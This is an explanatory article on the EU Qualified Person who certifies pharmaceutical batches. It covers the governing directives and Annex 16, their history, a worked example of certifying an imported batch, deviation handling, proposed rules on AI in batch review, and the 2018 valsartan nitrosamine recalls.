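# The Qualified Person for pharmaceutical batch release in European law

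## What a Qualified Person does and where the requirement came from

A Qualified Person (QP) is the named individual who must certify each batch of a medicine before its manufacturer or importer may sell it in the European Union. The QP has university training in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and works for the company as an employee or contractor. By signing an entry in a register, the QP declares that the company made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's official approval require. Regulators inspect factories and can suspend a company's licence, and a state laboratory may also examine batches of certain vaccines and blood products. For an ordinary batch of tablets, however, the QP makes the last check before sale.

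The requirement comes from an EU directive, which binds the Member States to a result but leaves each of them to write the national law that achieves it. QPs therefore have much the same task across the EU, but the punishment for wrongly certifying a batch, and the protection for QPs whose employers want them to do so, vary from country to country.

### Batches, authorisations and good manufacturing practice

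A batch is a defined quantity of medicine, made in one process or series of processes, that the manufacturer can expect to be uniform. Examples are all the tablets from one mix of powder or all the vials from one filling run. Many laboratory tests destroy what they test, so the manufacturer tests a sample, and the results hold for the rest of the batch only if it is uniform. Each pack bears a batch number, so a company that discovers a fault can recall only the affected packs. One bulk batch may become several finished batches when different sites pack it, and the QP certifies the finished batch.

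Every batch depends on two official permissions, often held by different companies. The marketing authorisation is the permission to sell a particular medicine. A national regulator grants it, or the European Commission does for medicines that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has assessed for the whole Union. It specifies what the medicine contains, how the manufacturer makes it, and which tests each batch must pass. The company that markets the medicine holds this authorisation, and it might not own a factory.

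The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's code on medicines for human use, requires companies that make or import medicines to hold a manufacturing authorisation. Under Article 40, a company needs one even if it does only part of the work, such as packaging, or makes medicines only for export. Pharmacists who prepare or repack medicines solely for retail supply in their own pharmacies are exempt. To obtain the authorisation, a company must specify its products and the places where it will make and test them, have suitable premises and equipment, and have the services of at least one QP. The competent authority (the national medicines regulator) sends its own agents to verify these particulars before deciding, which it must do within 90 days. The authorisation covers only the premises and products in the application.

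Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the EU's set of binding principles and detailed guidelines for making and testing medicines. It covers such things as clean premises, staff training, written procedures and a record of each production step. Manufacturers need it because testing a sample can easily miss a fault that affects only a few vials, so their working methods have to prevent such faults. Article 46 obliges every holder of a manufacturing authorisation to comply with GMP, and Article 47 makes the Commission responsible for laying down the principles and publishing the guidelines. Annex 16 to those guidelines covers certification by a QP.

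For example, company A might hold the marketing authorisation for a blood-pressure tablet and sell it under its own name, while company B presses the tablets in Spain and company C packs them in Belgium. B and C each need a manufacturing authorisation and therefore a QP. A needs neither unless it makes or imports something itself. If C is responsible for releasing the packs to the market, C's QP certifies the finished batch. For the pressing, C's QP may rely on a confirmation, which is a signed statement from B's QP that this stage complied.

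### Articles 48, 51 and 52

All three articles address the Member States, which must see to it that companies and QPs do certain things.

Article 48(1) requires each member state to ensure that the holder of a manufacturing authorisation has the services of at least one QP "permanently and continuously at his disposal". A company therefore cannot hire a QP only for an inspection. If it has to replace its QP unexpectedly, it must inform the competent authority immediately. The article refers to the QP's "services", so the QP need not be an employee. Article 46(e) requires the holder to equip the QP for the work, and Article 48(2) lets a qualified holder act as the QP.

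Article 51 contains the task itself. What the QP must secure depends on where the batch comes from:

- For a batch made within the EU, the QP is responsible for securing that the manufacturer made and checked it in compliance with the law of the Member State concerned and with the marketing authorisation.
- For a batch from outside the EU, the QP is responsible for securing that it has undergone, in a Member State, a full qualitative analysis (which identifies what is in the product), a quantitative analysis (which measures how much) of at least all the active substances, and whatever other tests the marketing authorisation makes necessary.

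"Securing" means that the QP must make sure that others have run the tests and watched the machines.

Read by itself, the rule on imports concerns only laboratory analysis, and a product can pass its tests even if the factory that made it was dirty or badly run. The first version of Annex 16, the European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2001), addressed this by stating that the QP should also ensure that the foreign manufacturer worked to standards at least equivalent to EU GMP. Under Article 51(2), the QP does not have to repeat the tests if the EU has made arrangements with the exporting country to ensure that manufacturers there apply equivalent GMP and carry out the tests themselves.

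If a batch has undergone these controls in one Member State and comes with control reports signed by the QP, the other states must accept it without repeating the controls. The QP must also ensure that packs for the EU market carry the required safety features, which let a pharmacist verify that a pack is authentic and see whether anyone has opened it. Legislators added this duty in 2011, but it took effect only in February 2019, three years after the Commission published the detailed rules.

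Article 51(3) requires the QP to certify in a register or equivalent document that each production batch satisfies the article. The register must be kept up to date as operations proceed and remain available to the competent authority's agents for the period set by national law, which must be at least five years. In the first Annex 16, the Commission said this system was meant to ensure that a batch complied before it reached the market and that, if a defect needed investigation or a company had to recall a batch, the QP who certified it and the relevant records would be "readily identifiable".

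Article 52 requires Member States to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, but leaves them a good deal of discretion over how. A state may use "appropriate administrative measures" or subject QPs to a professional code of conduct, such as one enforced by a chamber of pharmacists. It may also allow a QP to be suspended temporarily as soon as administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin, before any failure has been established.

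The directive sets no criminal penalty for a QP who certifies a bad batch. The only clause on damages in its manufacturing rules, in Article 47a, applies to the holder of the manufacturing authorisation, whom it treats as a producer under the EU's product liability law. Article 118a, added in 2011, requires Member States to lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches of the national rules adopted under the directive. Each state decides what the penalties are and whether they apply to the QP or only to the company. Whether a QP can go to prison therefore depends on national law, and the answer may differ between, for example, Germany and Ireland.

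### What the QP does not answer for

When the Commission revised Annex 16 in 2015, it expressly distinguished the QP's responsibility from the marketing authorisation holder's. The holder bears ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime, while the QP must ensure that each batch complies with the law, the marketing authorisation and GMP.

If a correctly made medicine turns out after some years to damage the liver in one patient out of ten thousand, the holder has to report this and change the leaflet or withdraw the medicine. The QPs who certified the batches did nothing wrong, because every batch matched the authorisation. If a batch leaves the factory with twice the intended dose in each tablet, the QP's certification was wrong. The holder is also responsible in that case, because its responsibilities include quality.

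Certification also differs from physical release. The warehouse keeps a finished batch in quarantine, either behind a barrier or under a block in the stock system. In its 2015 text, the Commission divided batch release into the checking of manufacture and testing, the QP's certification, and the transfer of the batch to saleable stock or its export. A warehouse clerk can carry out the transfer, even at a different site from the QP's if the two sites have a written agreement covering this. People in the industry often say that the QP "releases" a batch, which blurs the difference between certification and physical release. A company may keep a certified batch in its warehouse for commercial reasons as long as the product's shelf life allows, but it must not ship an uncertified one. If a clerk does so by mistake, the fault lies in the company's release procedure, and the QP has made no false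 statement.

### From thalidomide to the first QPs

European medicines law began with the thalidomide disaster. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. The company withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe limb malformations in newborns. It harmed about ten thousand newborns worldwide. At the time, West Germany had no official system for assessing a medicine's safety before sale.

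The Council of the European Economic Community, which then had six members, adopted its first directive on medicines, Directive 65/65/EEC, in January 1965. The directive introduced the marketing authorisation, which a company had to obtain from an authority before it could put a branded, ready-prepared medicine on the market. The authority had to refuse if the medicine was harmful in normal use, lacked a therapeutic effect or did not have the composition that the applicant declared. Without naming thalidomide, the legislators wrote that the primary purpose of any such rules was to protect public health, and that the rules should not hinder the pharmaceutical industry or trade in medicines within the Community.

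The 1965 directive did not require a Qualified Person (QP). The holder of an authorisation had to provide proof of the controls on the finished product, but no individual had to sign for a batch. The thalidomide disaster, which preceded the directive, does little to explain why a person should sign for each batch. The substance itself was harmful, so a conscientious QP would have certified batch after batch. People often trace the QP back to thalidomide, and the two are connected through the 1965 directive, because a QP needs an authorised composition and process against which to check a batch.

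The requirement came from Directive 75/319/EEC, which the Council adopted in May 1975, when the Community had nine members. The Directive introduced the manufacturing authorisation at Community level and, with it, the QP, including the two duties, the register and the choice between administrative measures and a professional code. The legislators gave two reasons. They wanted medicines to move freely between countries without each country repeating the controls of the last, and they thought this required minimum requirements for manufacture and import. They also wanted someone with minimum qualifications to supervise and control manufacture in every Member State. The two reasons are connected, because a regulator in Copenhagen who gives up the right to retest a batch from Milan wants to know who vouched for it there and that this person was properly trained.

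The Council let people already doing the work when the 1975 directive began to apply continue without meeting the new qualification conditions. This transitional rule remains in the present code as Article 50, and the present conditions are in Article 49.

### The 2001 code and Annex 16

By the end of the twentieth century, the Community's medicines law was spread across a dozen or so directives and their amendments. In November 2001 the European Parliament and Council combined them in Directive 2001/83/EC to make the law clearer. The QP provisions changed little except in numbering, with the old Articles 21, 22 and 25 becoming Articles 48, 51 and 52.

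Later amendments did change the substance. In 2004 the legislators rewrote the rule on imports so that it applies to any medicine coming from a third country, "irrespective of whether the product has been manufactured in the Community". A medicine made in the EU, exported and then reimported therefore needs the same full analysis as any other import. Directive 2011/62/EU, whose declared aim was to keep falsified medicines out of the legal supply chain, added the QP's duty concerning safety features. It also required manufacturing authorisation holders to audit the makers and distributors of their active substances.

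Annex 16 was developed alongside the code. A working party of the Commission and national inspectors discussed it from June 1999, put drafts out for comment twice, and finished in July 2001. The annex took effect in January 2002. It addressed a gap in Article 51, which is written as if one QP could oversee a batch from beginning to end. In practice, companies had spread production, packaging and testing over several sites and firms. The European Commission acknowledged that a single QP in industry usually cannot be closely involved with every stage of manufacture. It therefore allowed the certifying QP to rely on confirmations from other QPs, provided this reliance was well founded and based on a written agreement and a quality system that the certifying QP had accepted. Correct manufacture of the batch remained that QP's overall concern, however many sites were involved. The annex also listed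 eight matters for the QP to settle before signing, from compliance with the marketing authorisation to "any other factors of which he is aware" that are relevant to quality.

This considerably changed what the signature meant in practice. In 1975 a QP could plausibly have known the factory and most of the people in it, but from 2002 the EU's guidelines described a QP who often relies on other people's statements when certifying a batch.

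The Commission published its revision of the annex in October 2015, and it came into operation in April 2016. The Commission attributed the revision to the globalisation of supply chains, new quality control strategies, the 2011 directive, and differences in how Member States had interpreted the old annex. The new text distinguished the marketing authorisation holder's responsibility from the QP's, and certification from transfer to saleable stock. It also included a section on unexpected deviations, which are unplanned departures from the approved process or from GMP, and the conditions under which a QP may certify a batch despite one.

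### The directive of 2026

The EU has now replaced the 2001 code, though the replacement does not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a new directive and an accompanying regulation on 26 April 2023, and the Council adopted its positions on 28 September 2026, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff in *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 without a vote on the package. According to its press release *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026), the President announced in plenary that the package counted as adopted on the basis of the agreement the legislators had reached the year before.

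The new law, Directive (EU) 2026/2649, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026. It and the accompanying Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) from EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines. Most provisions apply from December 2028. Member States must transpose the directive into national law, and the rules under Directive 2001/83/EC continue until the new ones apply, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox points out in *EU Pharma Package* (2026). A QP who certifies a batch in 2027 will therefore still do so under Article 51 of the 2001 directive.

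The QP's basic task changes little in the consolidated text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, which covers QPs in Articles 151 to 154. Those numbers may well differ in the Official Journal, because the text still contained inserted articles with numbers such as 26b. The wording of the two duties and of the five-year minimum for the register is almost the same as in the 2001 code. Member States can still choose between administrative measures and a professional code, and suspension stays optional. There are two large additions. The QP must be "residing and operating in the Union", which Article 48 of the 2001 code does not require. The QP also becomes responsible for supervising and auditing decentralised sites, such as a hospital that carries out the last steps of manufacture close to the patient.

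## Certifying an imported batch made and tested by others

The QP who certifies a batch may never have seen the factory that made it. Suppose a company sells cetirizine 10 mg tablets, an allergy medicine, in Ireland. A plant in China makes the active substance, and a factory in India mixes it with the other ingredients and presses the tablets. A site in Portugal imports the tablets in bulk, tests them and packs them into cartons. A QP at the company's Irish site then certifies the finished packs. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) applies to any such chain, however many countries it crosses.

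The QP in Ireland works mainly from documents that other people have signed:

| Stage | What reaches the QP in Ireland | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Active substance, China | Certificate of analysis, which gives the test results for the consignment | The plant's quality department |
| Active substance, China | Audit report on the plant | The lead auditor |
| Tablets, India | Batch record or a summary of it, with reports of any deviations and a certificate of analysis | Production and quality staff at the factory |
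| Tablets, India | Audit report on the factory | The lead auditor |
| Tablets, India | GMP certificate issued after an official inspection | The EU regulator that inspected the factory |
| Import, testing and packing, Portugal | Confirmation, with the laboratory's results | The QP at the Portuguese site |

Only the last of these signatories is a QP. O'Sullivan, who inspects manufacturers for Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, reminded a forum of QPs in Dublin that a factory outside the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) has no QP with whom a European one can share responsibility (*Question & Answers*, 2026). The European QPs therefore need other ways to satisfy themselves about the work in China and India.

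An active substance shipped directly from the Chinese plant to Portugal would normally need a written confirmation from the Chinese authorities that the plant works to standards equivalent to the EU's. That rule does not cover an active substance that arrives inside tablets.

The EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a collection of answers agreed by national inspectors, calls for a direct written contract between the marketing authorisation holder and the company whose QP certifies the batch. The certifying company also needs such a contract with each site that makes, imports, tests or stores the batch before certification. In exceptional cases, it may accept a chain of contracts instead, for example where a trading firm hires the Indian factory. The certifying company must then have access to every contract in the chain, assess the arrangement in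 writing, approve changes in advance and make sure someone audits every party.

### Three personal duties and 21 others

Annex 16 separates what QPs must ensure personally from what they may delegate. The personal duties, in paragraph 1.6, are to ensure that:

- the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification
- the company and the QP have met any additional requirements of national law
- the register records the certification.

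All three concern the validity of the signature. A QP could settle them without opening the batch record.

The checks on the medicine itself are in paragraph 1.7, which contains 21 points. The QP is responsible for securing them all but may give the tasks to trained staff or to outside firms. They cover:

- The materials and their suppliers (seven points). The QP must have a document, preferably a diagram, that traces the supply chain up to certification. Auditors must have visited the sites that make and test the medicine and its active substance, and the QP must be able to read their reports. Starting and packaging materials must come from approved sources and meet their specifications. There are separate points on GMP for the active substance, on its importation, on the inactive ingredients and on the risk of diseases such as BSE from animal materials.
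- Agreement with the marketing authorisation (four points). The sites, the manufacturing and testing methods and the final test results must all match it. The company must also have dealt with any commitments it made to regulators after approval, and its continuing tests on stored samples must still support certification.
- The work on the batch (five points). Staff must have followed GMP, completed and signed the records, and made all the checks required during production. The processes must remain validated, meaning that the company has shown that they give consistent results. Someone must have assessed any changes, and investigations must have gone far enough to support a decision.
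- The surrounding arrangements (five points). No complaint or recall may undermine the certification. The technical agreements, the programme of self-inspection and the arrangements for shipping must be in place, and the cartons must carry their safety features.

The European Commission accepts that a QP has to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system, which is a manufacturer's procedures, records, audits and training for ensuring quality. But the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A QP who delegates work therefore remains responsible for it and must be able to show why the trust was reasonable.

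O'Sullivan described some of what this assurance involves for a contract factory outside the EU. A company should schedule its next audit according to the complexity of the work, the findings of the last audit, the number and seriousness of deviations and complaints, and any warnings from regulators. It should also check periodically that the factory's GMP status is still valid. If a regulator finds that a contractor has unreliable data, the EMA expects the company to assess the risk to its own products and, if necessary, stop using the contractor. Annex 16 also requires QPs to have detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility and to be able to prove that they keep their training up to date.

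### Confirmation by the QP in Portugal

For the work in Portugal, the QP in Ireland can rely on a confirmation. The model form in Annex 16 has eight fields:

1. the product and the stage of manufacture
2. the batch number
3. the name and address of the site
4. the reference of the technical quality agreement
5. the confirmation statement
6. the name of the QP
7. the QP's signature
8. the date.

In the statement, the QP confirms that the site did the work in full compliance with EU GMP and with the terms in the agreement meant to ensure compliance with the marketing authorisation. The certifying company supplies those terms, so if they contain a mistake, the QP can honestly confirm work that does not comply with the authorisation. A QP at a site that does only part of the work must at least confirm compliance with GMP and the agreement. If the QP must also confirm compliance with the marketing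 authorisation itself, the company should give the QP access to the relevant parts of it.

A QP must certify imported bulk products, such as unpacked tablets, even though the company cannot yet release them for sale (Gnibl, 2020, *Certification of products manufactured outside the EU*).

The QP who certifies the finished batch may take full responsibility for every stage or share it with the QPs who confirmed particular stages. If they share it, all parties must formally agree on a document that divides the responsibilities and specifies who assesses the effect of any deviation. The EMA confirms that the certifying QP still keeps overall responsibility.

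It is unclear how much "sharing" relieves the final QP of responsibility. A sensible reading is that the Portuguese QP is responsible for the truth of the confirmation, while the Irish QP is responsible for relying on it without good reason and for everything that no other QP has confirmed. That would include the work in China and India, unless the written agreement assigns part of it to the Portuguese QP.

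### Audit reports

Assurance about the Indian factory and the Chinese plant comes from different sources. For a factory that makes marketed medicines outside the EU, O'Sullivan expects either an EU GMP certificate or, in a country that has a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, approval by that country's regulator. EU law does not require routine inspections of plants that make active substances, so the assurance comes mainly from the manufacturing authorisation holder's own audits. According to the EMA, a favourable official inspection can help a company decide which suppliers to audit first, but it does not replace the audit.

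Few companies can afford to send their own specialists to every supplier, so many hire audit firms. An audit report for a Chinese plant should name the auditors and their employers, give the audit dates, and record which buildings and production stages they examined and whether anyone refused them access. It should classify each deficiency by seriousness, assess the plant's proposed remedies and end with a recommendation. At least the lead auditor signs it. Before releasing the medicine, the QP must know that the auditors made a positive recommendation.

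The inspectors revised their answers on these audits in April 2025, according to the EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Under the current text, the QP is ultimately responsible for ensuring that the company properly evaluates a third party's report, and a written final assessment must summarise that evaluation. The assessment should cover the audit contract, the scope and length of the visit, the auditors' competence, the planned frequency of audits and the follow-up of deficiencies.

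The assessment must also deal with conflicts of interest. The EMA's examples include auditors who used to work for the plant, who receive a bonus for a favourable result, or whose firm profits from selling the same report to several manufacturers. If a conflict emerges after the QP has relied on a report, the QP may have to reassess the report. The inspectors generally do not favour paper-only audits and accept them only as an interim measure between visits.

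A QP also signs a declaration about the active substance for the marketing authorisation application. According to the EMA's *Questions and answers on how should third party audit(s) be reflected* (2025), the declaration should list the manufacturing authorisation holder and the body that performed the audit. It should omit contractors that had no direct part in the audit, such as an intermediary between the two, because the holder keeps ultimate responsibility and listing a contractor would not transfer any of it.

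### Testing on arrival

The EU has no mutual recognition agreement with India, so the Portuguese laboratory must carry out the full import analysis even if the Indian factory has already run every test. The QP must also consider how the batch and the samples travelled, because tablets that spent three days in an overheated container may no longer match a sample that went by air.

The place of sampling was an important change between the draft and the final text of Annex 16. In its 2013 draft, the European Commission's *Annex 16 Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release*, it would have required companies to take the samples after the batch arrived. Extra samples from the foreign factory were possible only where those taken on arrival might not represent the batch properly, as in tests for sterility. The final version lets a company take them at the factory, provided that it:

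- audits the factory's sampling and assesses the transport that follows
- completes a study that compares samples taken before shipment with samples taken after it
- tests random samples after import from time to time
- reviews unexpected results and notifies the regulator that supervises the certifying site.

Sampling at the factory lets a company start testing before the batch arrives. However, factory staff choose the tablets that the European laboratory tests, which makes the laboratory less valuable as an independent check. Periodic tests on arrival reduce this weakness but do not remove it.

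The rules are also relaxed for batches packed abroad. If the Indian factory packed one bulk batch as three finished batches, the European QPs could base their decisions on tests of the first to arrive. They would need a documented justification and evidence that each consignment was correctly stored, securely transported and properly identified. The draft would also have required a laboratory in Europe to check the identity and strength of every finished batch.

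Most arrangements that remove the duty to test again are mutual recognition agreements. The EU has these with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, and a similar arrangement with Israel. If a factory in the United States had made and tested the cetirizine tablets, the Portuguese laboratory would not have to test them again. This exemption has covered American batches since July 2019. QPs still have to certify each batch imported under these arrangements.

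The American agreement does not yet cover all products, and the EMA reported that work continued in 2025 on extending it to vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Since 1 October 2025, a further provision has allowed reliance on inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out in third countries. An FDA inspection of the Indian factory could therefore make an EU inspection unnecessary. The batch would still have to be tested in Portugal, because Annex 16 allows those tests to be skipped only under an agreement with the exporting country.

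Importers of cell and gene therapies can seek a separate exemption from repeat testing, since a batch may contain too few doses to spare any. According to the trade news item *ATMP from Third Countries*, the information they need includes the batch size, the number of units the tests would use up and a GMP certificate from a European regulator for the foreign laboratory.

A batch that needs no second test must still physically arrive at a site authorised to import it. O'Sullivan confirmed this when asked about a cell therapy with a shelf life of less than 96 hours. A company may ask the EMA to assess a different arrangement as part of the marketing authorisation, and regulators are discussing a common approach to waivers for exceptional cases.

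### Two deviations

Batch records usually show some deviation from the plan. For example, the registered process might require the Indian factory to dry the tablet mixture with air at 55 to 65 °C, but a faulty sensor might let the temperature reach 71 °C for ten minutes. Section 3 of Annex 16 allows the QP to consider certifying such a batch if several conditions hold.

First, the batch must meet all the registered specifications for its active substance, other ingredients, packaging materials and finished product, and the laboratory finds that it does. The deviation must also be unexpected, which it was because nobody knew the sensor was faulty. The factory must investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause, so its engineers replace the sensor, test the others and add an alarm. Finally, someone must assess the risk and conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.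 The company has earlier studies in which cetirizine withstood higher temperatures for several hours, and the tests show no additional impurities.

The company must also consider whether to add the batch to its stability testing programme, and here it adds it. For a biological medicine, it would have to allow for unexpected effects from even a small change in the process. The QP in Ireland reads the assessment and certifies the batch. Annex 16 permits the QP to certify but does not require it, so a QP who finds the studies unconvincing can refuse.

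The inspectors' answers, published by the EMA, cover some further cases. If the factory had dried two more batches before anyone noticed the fault, the QP could consider all three. Once staff know of the fault, another overheated batch is normally a change to the process, and the marketing authorisation holder must apply for a variation (an official amendment to the authorisation). In exceptional cases, the QP may continue to certify batches while the factory works on a remedy, if regulators confirm that there would otherwise be a shortage. A batch that has missed a registered limit during production may also qualify for the exception if the risk assessment shows no effect on the process or the product. The exception does not cover a failed test on the finished tablets.

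O'Sullivan accepts that a QP may certify a batch while a deviation at the factory is still formally open, provided that the investigation has produced enough information and the company documents its decision before certification. If production continues before the permanent remedy is ready, he expects temporary measures to protect the next batches.

Suppose the registered mixing time is 20 minutes, and the production manager in India cuts it to 12 to get the tablets onto a ship in time. The manager approves the change in advance and records it as a "planned deviation". The mixture is uniform, every test result is within its limits, and the risk assessment finds the effect negligible. The QP must refuse this batch, even though its results may be better than those of the overheated batch.

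Planned deviations fall outside section 3. If the company wants a shorter mixing time, the marketing authorisation holder has to apply for a variation. Otherwise a company could change its approved process one batch at a time, with only its own QP to judge whether the change was safe. Section 3 also does not cover cases where the holder obtains a variation but forgets to tell the factory, which goes on using the old process.

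### The certificate and what it is worth outside the EU

If the QP in Ireland is satisfied, the QP makes the entry in the register that the law requires. Annex 16 also contains a model batch certificate with seven fields, which might look like this for the tablets:

| Field | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Name, strength, dosage form and pack size, as printed on the pack | Cetirizine 10 mg tablets, 30 tablets |
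| 2. Batch number of the finished product | C218-01 |
| 3. Destination country or countries, at least when within the EU | Ireland |
| 4. Certification statement | All manufacturing stages complied fully with EU GMP and with the Irish marketing authorisation |
| 5. Name of the certifying QP | The QP at the Irish site |
| 6. Signature of the QP | Signed by the QP |
| 7. Date of signature | The day of certification |

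The suffix in the batch number links the cartons to bulk batch C218, which helps in a recall. The statement covers every stage, including the drying in India. The form has no field for deviations, reservations or the names of QPs who confirmed earlier stages, so anyone who wants to know how the QP reached the decision has to consult the underlying records. According to the trade news item *EU GMP Guide*, manufacturers also use an internationally harmonised certificate for bulk and partly packed products.

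Until certification, the cartons must stay at the Portuguese site or travel under quarantine to another approved site. Once the QP has certified the batch, the Irish company sends the warehouse a formal and unambiguous notice of this, as their technical agreement prescribes. Under answers the EMA published in July 2023, a QP may certify remotely if the national regulator accepts this, but must be within the European Economic Area or Northern Ireland and have access to all the necessary information. The QP must still know the processes and, where applicable, spend time on site.

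QPs sometimes "certify" batches that never enter Europe. An Indian factory might ask an EU QP to sign for tablets that it is sending to Kenya, because the buyer trusts a European signature. In an answer published in December 2025, the inspectors' group stated that EU law provides no role for QPs when a batch is not made in the EU or European Economic Area, not intended for its market and not physically imported. No manufacturing authorisation covers this activity and no EU regulator inspects it, so the company must not refer to EU legislation in the batch documents. Even if the QP checked the Kenyan batch just as carefully, the signature would lack the official supervision that gives the Irish certificate much of its value.

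### AI in batch review

A batch record can run to hundreds of pages, and companies already use software to shorten the review. The EMA permits review by exception, in which a system reports the entries outside set limits so the reviewer can concentrate on them. The company must first test and validate the system and the report it produces. The depth of the remaining review depends on the exceptions and on the company's experience with the process.

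Annex 22, a proposed addition to the GMP guidelines, would set rules for artificial intelligence. The Commission published the draft on 10 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, has published the same proposal. The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models would have to be static, meaning they do not keep learning during use. According to the EMA, companies should not use adaptive or probabilistic models, including large language models, for critical tasks under the draft. The trade magazine European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft allows language models in non-critical work.

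In the cetirizine example, the Portuguese site could probably use a fixed model to find chipped tablets in camera images if it tested the model properly. It could not use a language model to establish for the QP that the Indian batch record contained no deviations, because certification would then depend on the model's output. Using a language model to draft a summary of a customer complaint might count as non-critical if a trained employee checks the summary against the original.

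The restriction on language models may be dropped. Many commenters wanted regulators to judge each use by its risk instead of excluding a type of technology. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group at the EMA, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters were considering this change. The EMA held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with human oversight and accountability among its topics. The trade news item *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reported that the inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI services to drug manufacturers, still treated the annex as a consultation draft in its update of 19 October.

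Whatever the final text, O'Sullivan told the QPs in Dublin that a company and its responsible staff are accountable for decisions based on an AI model's output. He advised them to have people verify that output or use other safeguards, and said inspectors may ask about AI at the opening meeting of an inspection.

There is no sign yet of a similar revision of Annex 16. It is not on the EMA's list of GMP texts that inspectors worked on in 2025, or among the texts due by the end of 2026, which are Chapters 1 and 4 and Annexes 15 and 22. Inspectors have instead developed its interpretation through their published answers. The Commission will eventually have to replace at least the annex's references to the 2001 directive.

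### Does the signature certify only paperwork?

It is largely accurate to describe the QP in Ireland as having certified a file. As Annex 16 allows, the QP may have certified the batch without seeing the dryer or the tablets, relying on an auditor who spent a few days in China and on records written by people who wanted the batch to ship.

A batch's documents can also be misleading. The EMA describes poisonings caused by diethylene glycol, a toxic liquid that has repeatedly contaminated ingredients such as glycerol. The victims include many children in Gambia and Indonesia, whose deaths led to international alerts in 2022 and 2023. Past cases suggest that manufacturers relied on suppliers' certificates of analysis without fully testing the material, and that the certificates did not make its origin clear. European regulators now expect manufacturers to test incoming glycerol for diethylene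 glycol, normally sampling every container.

In another example from the EMA, a laboratory had stored the raw data of invalidated tests separately from the files its reviewers checked, and the company could not explain why it had invalidated the tests. A QP who received only the summary would have had no reason to ask about them. The EMA requires companies to review the original electronic data before they decide on a batch because a printout can leave out failed runs.

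The tests in Portugal partly answer the objection because they examine the tablets themselves. But they can detect only what the laboratory looks for, and the valsartan that companies recalled in 2018 contained an impurity that the routine tests did not cover.

Defenders of the system can reply that certification makes one person answer for the whole chain. Without the QP in Ireland, the Chinese plant, the Indian factory, the audit firm and the Portuguese site could each show that they had done their own part, while nobody had checked whether the parts fitted together. If the Chinese plant changed a solvent and told the Indian factory, which did not pass the news on, nobody at any one site would know the whole problem. Because the QP has to certify all the stages, he or she has a reason to insist on being told about such changes and to write this into the agreements.

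The QP can also demand better evidence when trust in a factory declines. One question at the Dublin forum was how a QP should balance reliance on systems against first-hand evidence when a factory still has its licence but has not resolved critical findings. O'Sullivan answered that this depends on the risks in each case, and suggested considering another factory, placing a representative in the plant, holding regular meetings about deviations and remedies, and reviewing more of the batch documents.

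This reply is convincing only if the QP knows enough to notice what is missing and can refuse to sign. Naming a responsible person adds no evidence to the file by itself. Annex 16 addresses the QP's knowledge by requiring training, access to records and familiarity with the process. It does not protect QPs whose employers object when they refuse to sign.

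## The contaminated valsartan recalls of 2018

For about six years, QPs in Europe certified valsartan tablets that contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. Valsartan treats high blood pressure and heart failure. The worst contamination was in the active substance made by the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai. On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for solvent residues, which turned out to be NDMA. The EU authorities learned of it the same month.

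On 5 July the European Commission asked the EMA to review all valsartan medicines. In September the EMA's committee for human medicines extended the review to four related drugs (candesartan, irbesartan, losartan and olmesartan). All five belong to a group called the sartans.

### How the NDMA formed

Huahai approved a new manufacturing process for valsartan in November 2011, hoping to raise the yield and lower the cost, according to *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), the warning letter the FDA sent after inspecting the company's plant. The FDA redacted the name of the new solvent in the public copy, but the EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) attributes the NDMA to reactions involving dimethylformamide (DMF), a common solvent.

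A valsartan molecule contains a tetrazole, which is a ring of one carbon and four nitrogen atoms. The contamination arose when workers built this ring:

1. They reacted an intermediate product with an azide, a nitrogen-rich salt, in the presence of DMF.
2. Some of the DMF broke down into dimethylamine. Heat can cause this, and purchased DMF may also contain dimethylamine left over from its own production.
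3. Some azide remained. Because azide is highly reactive and damages DNA, the workers destroyed it with sodium nitrite and acid, which together form nitrous acid.
4. The nitrous acid also reacted with the dimethylamine, and this produced NDMA.

The timing of the ring-forming step also matters. Manufacturers of candesartan often form the ring early, so later purification can remove the NDMA, as the EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) on the sartans explains.

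Huahai concluded that only the new process was affected, but the FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process that did not use the solvent. Reused contaminated solvent and shared equipment can both carry NDMA into other products. More than two months after the first discovery, Huahai also reported a related carcinogen, N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), in valsartan it had made between 2011 and 2015.

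### Why the batches passed their tests

Valsartan's specification, the list of tests it had to pass and the limits for each, did not include NDMA, and the general test for impurities was not nearly sensitive enough to detect it. Wierer (2019), in *Supply Chain Management and Surveillance*, reported that laboratories usually control ordinary impurities at 500 to 1,000 parts per million (ppm), but nitrosamines, the chemical family of NDMA and NDEA, at 0.03 ppm. Wierer works at the EDQM, the Council of Europe body that coordinates Europe's state medicines laboratories.

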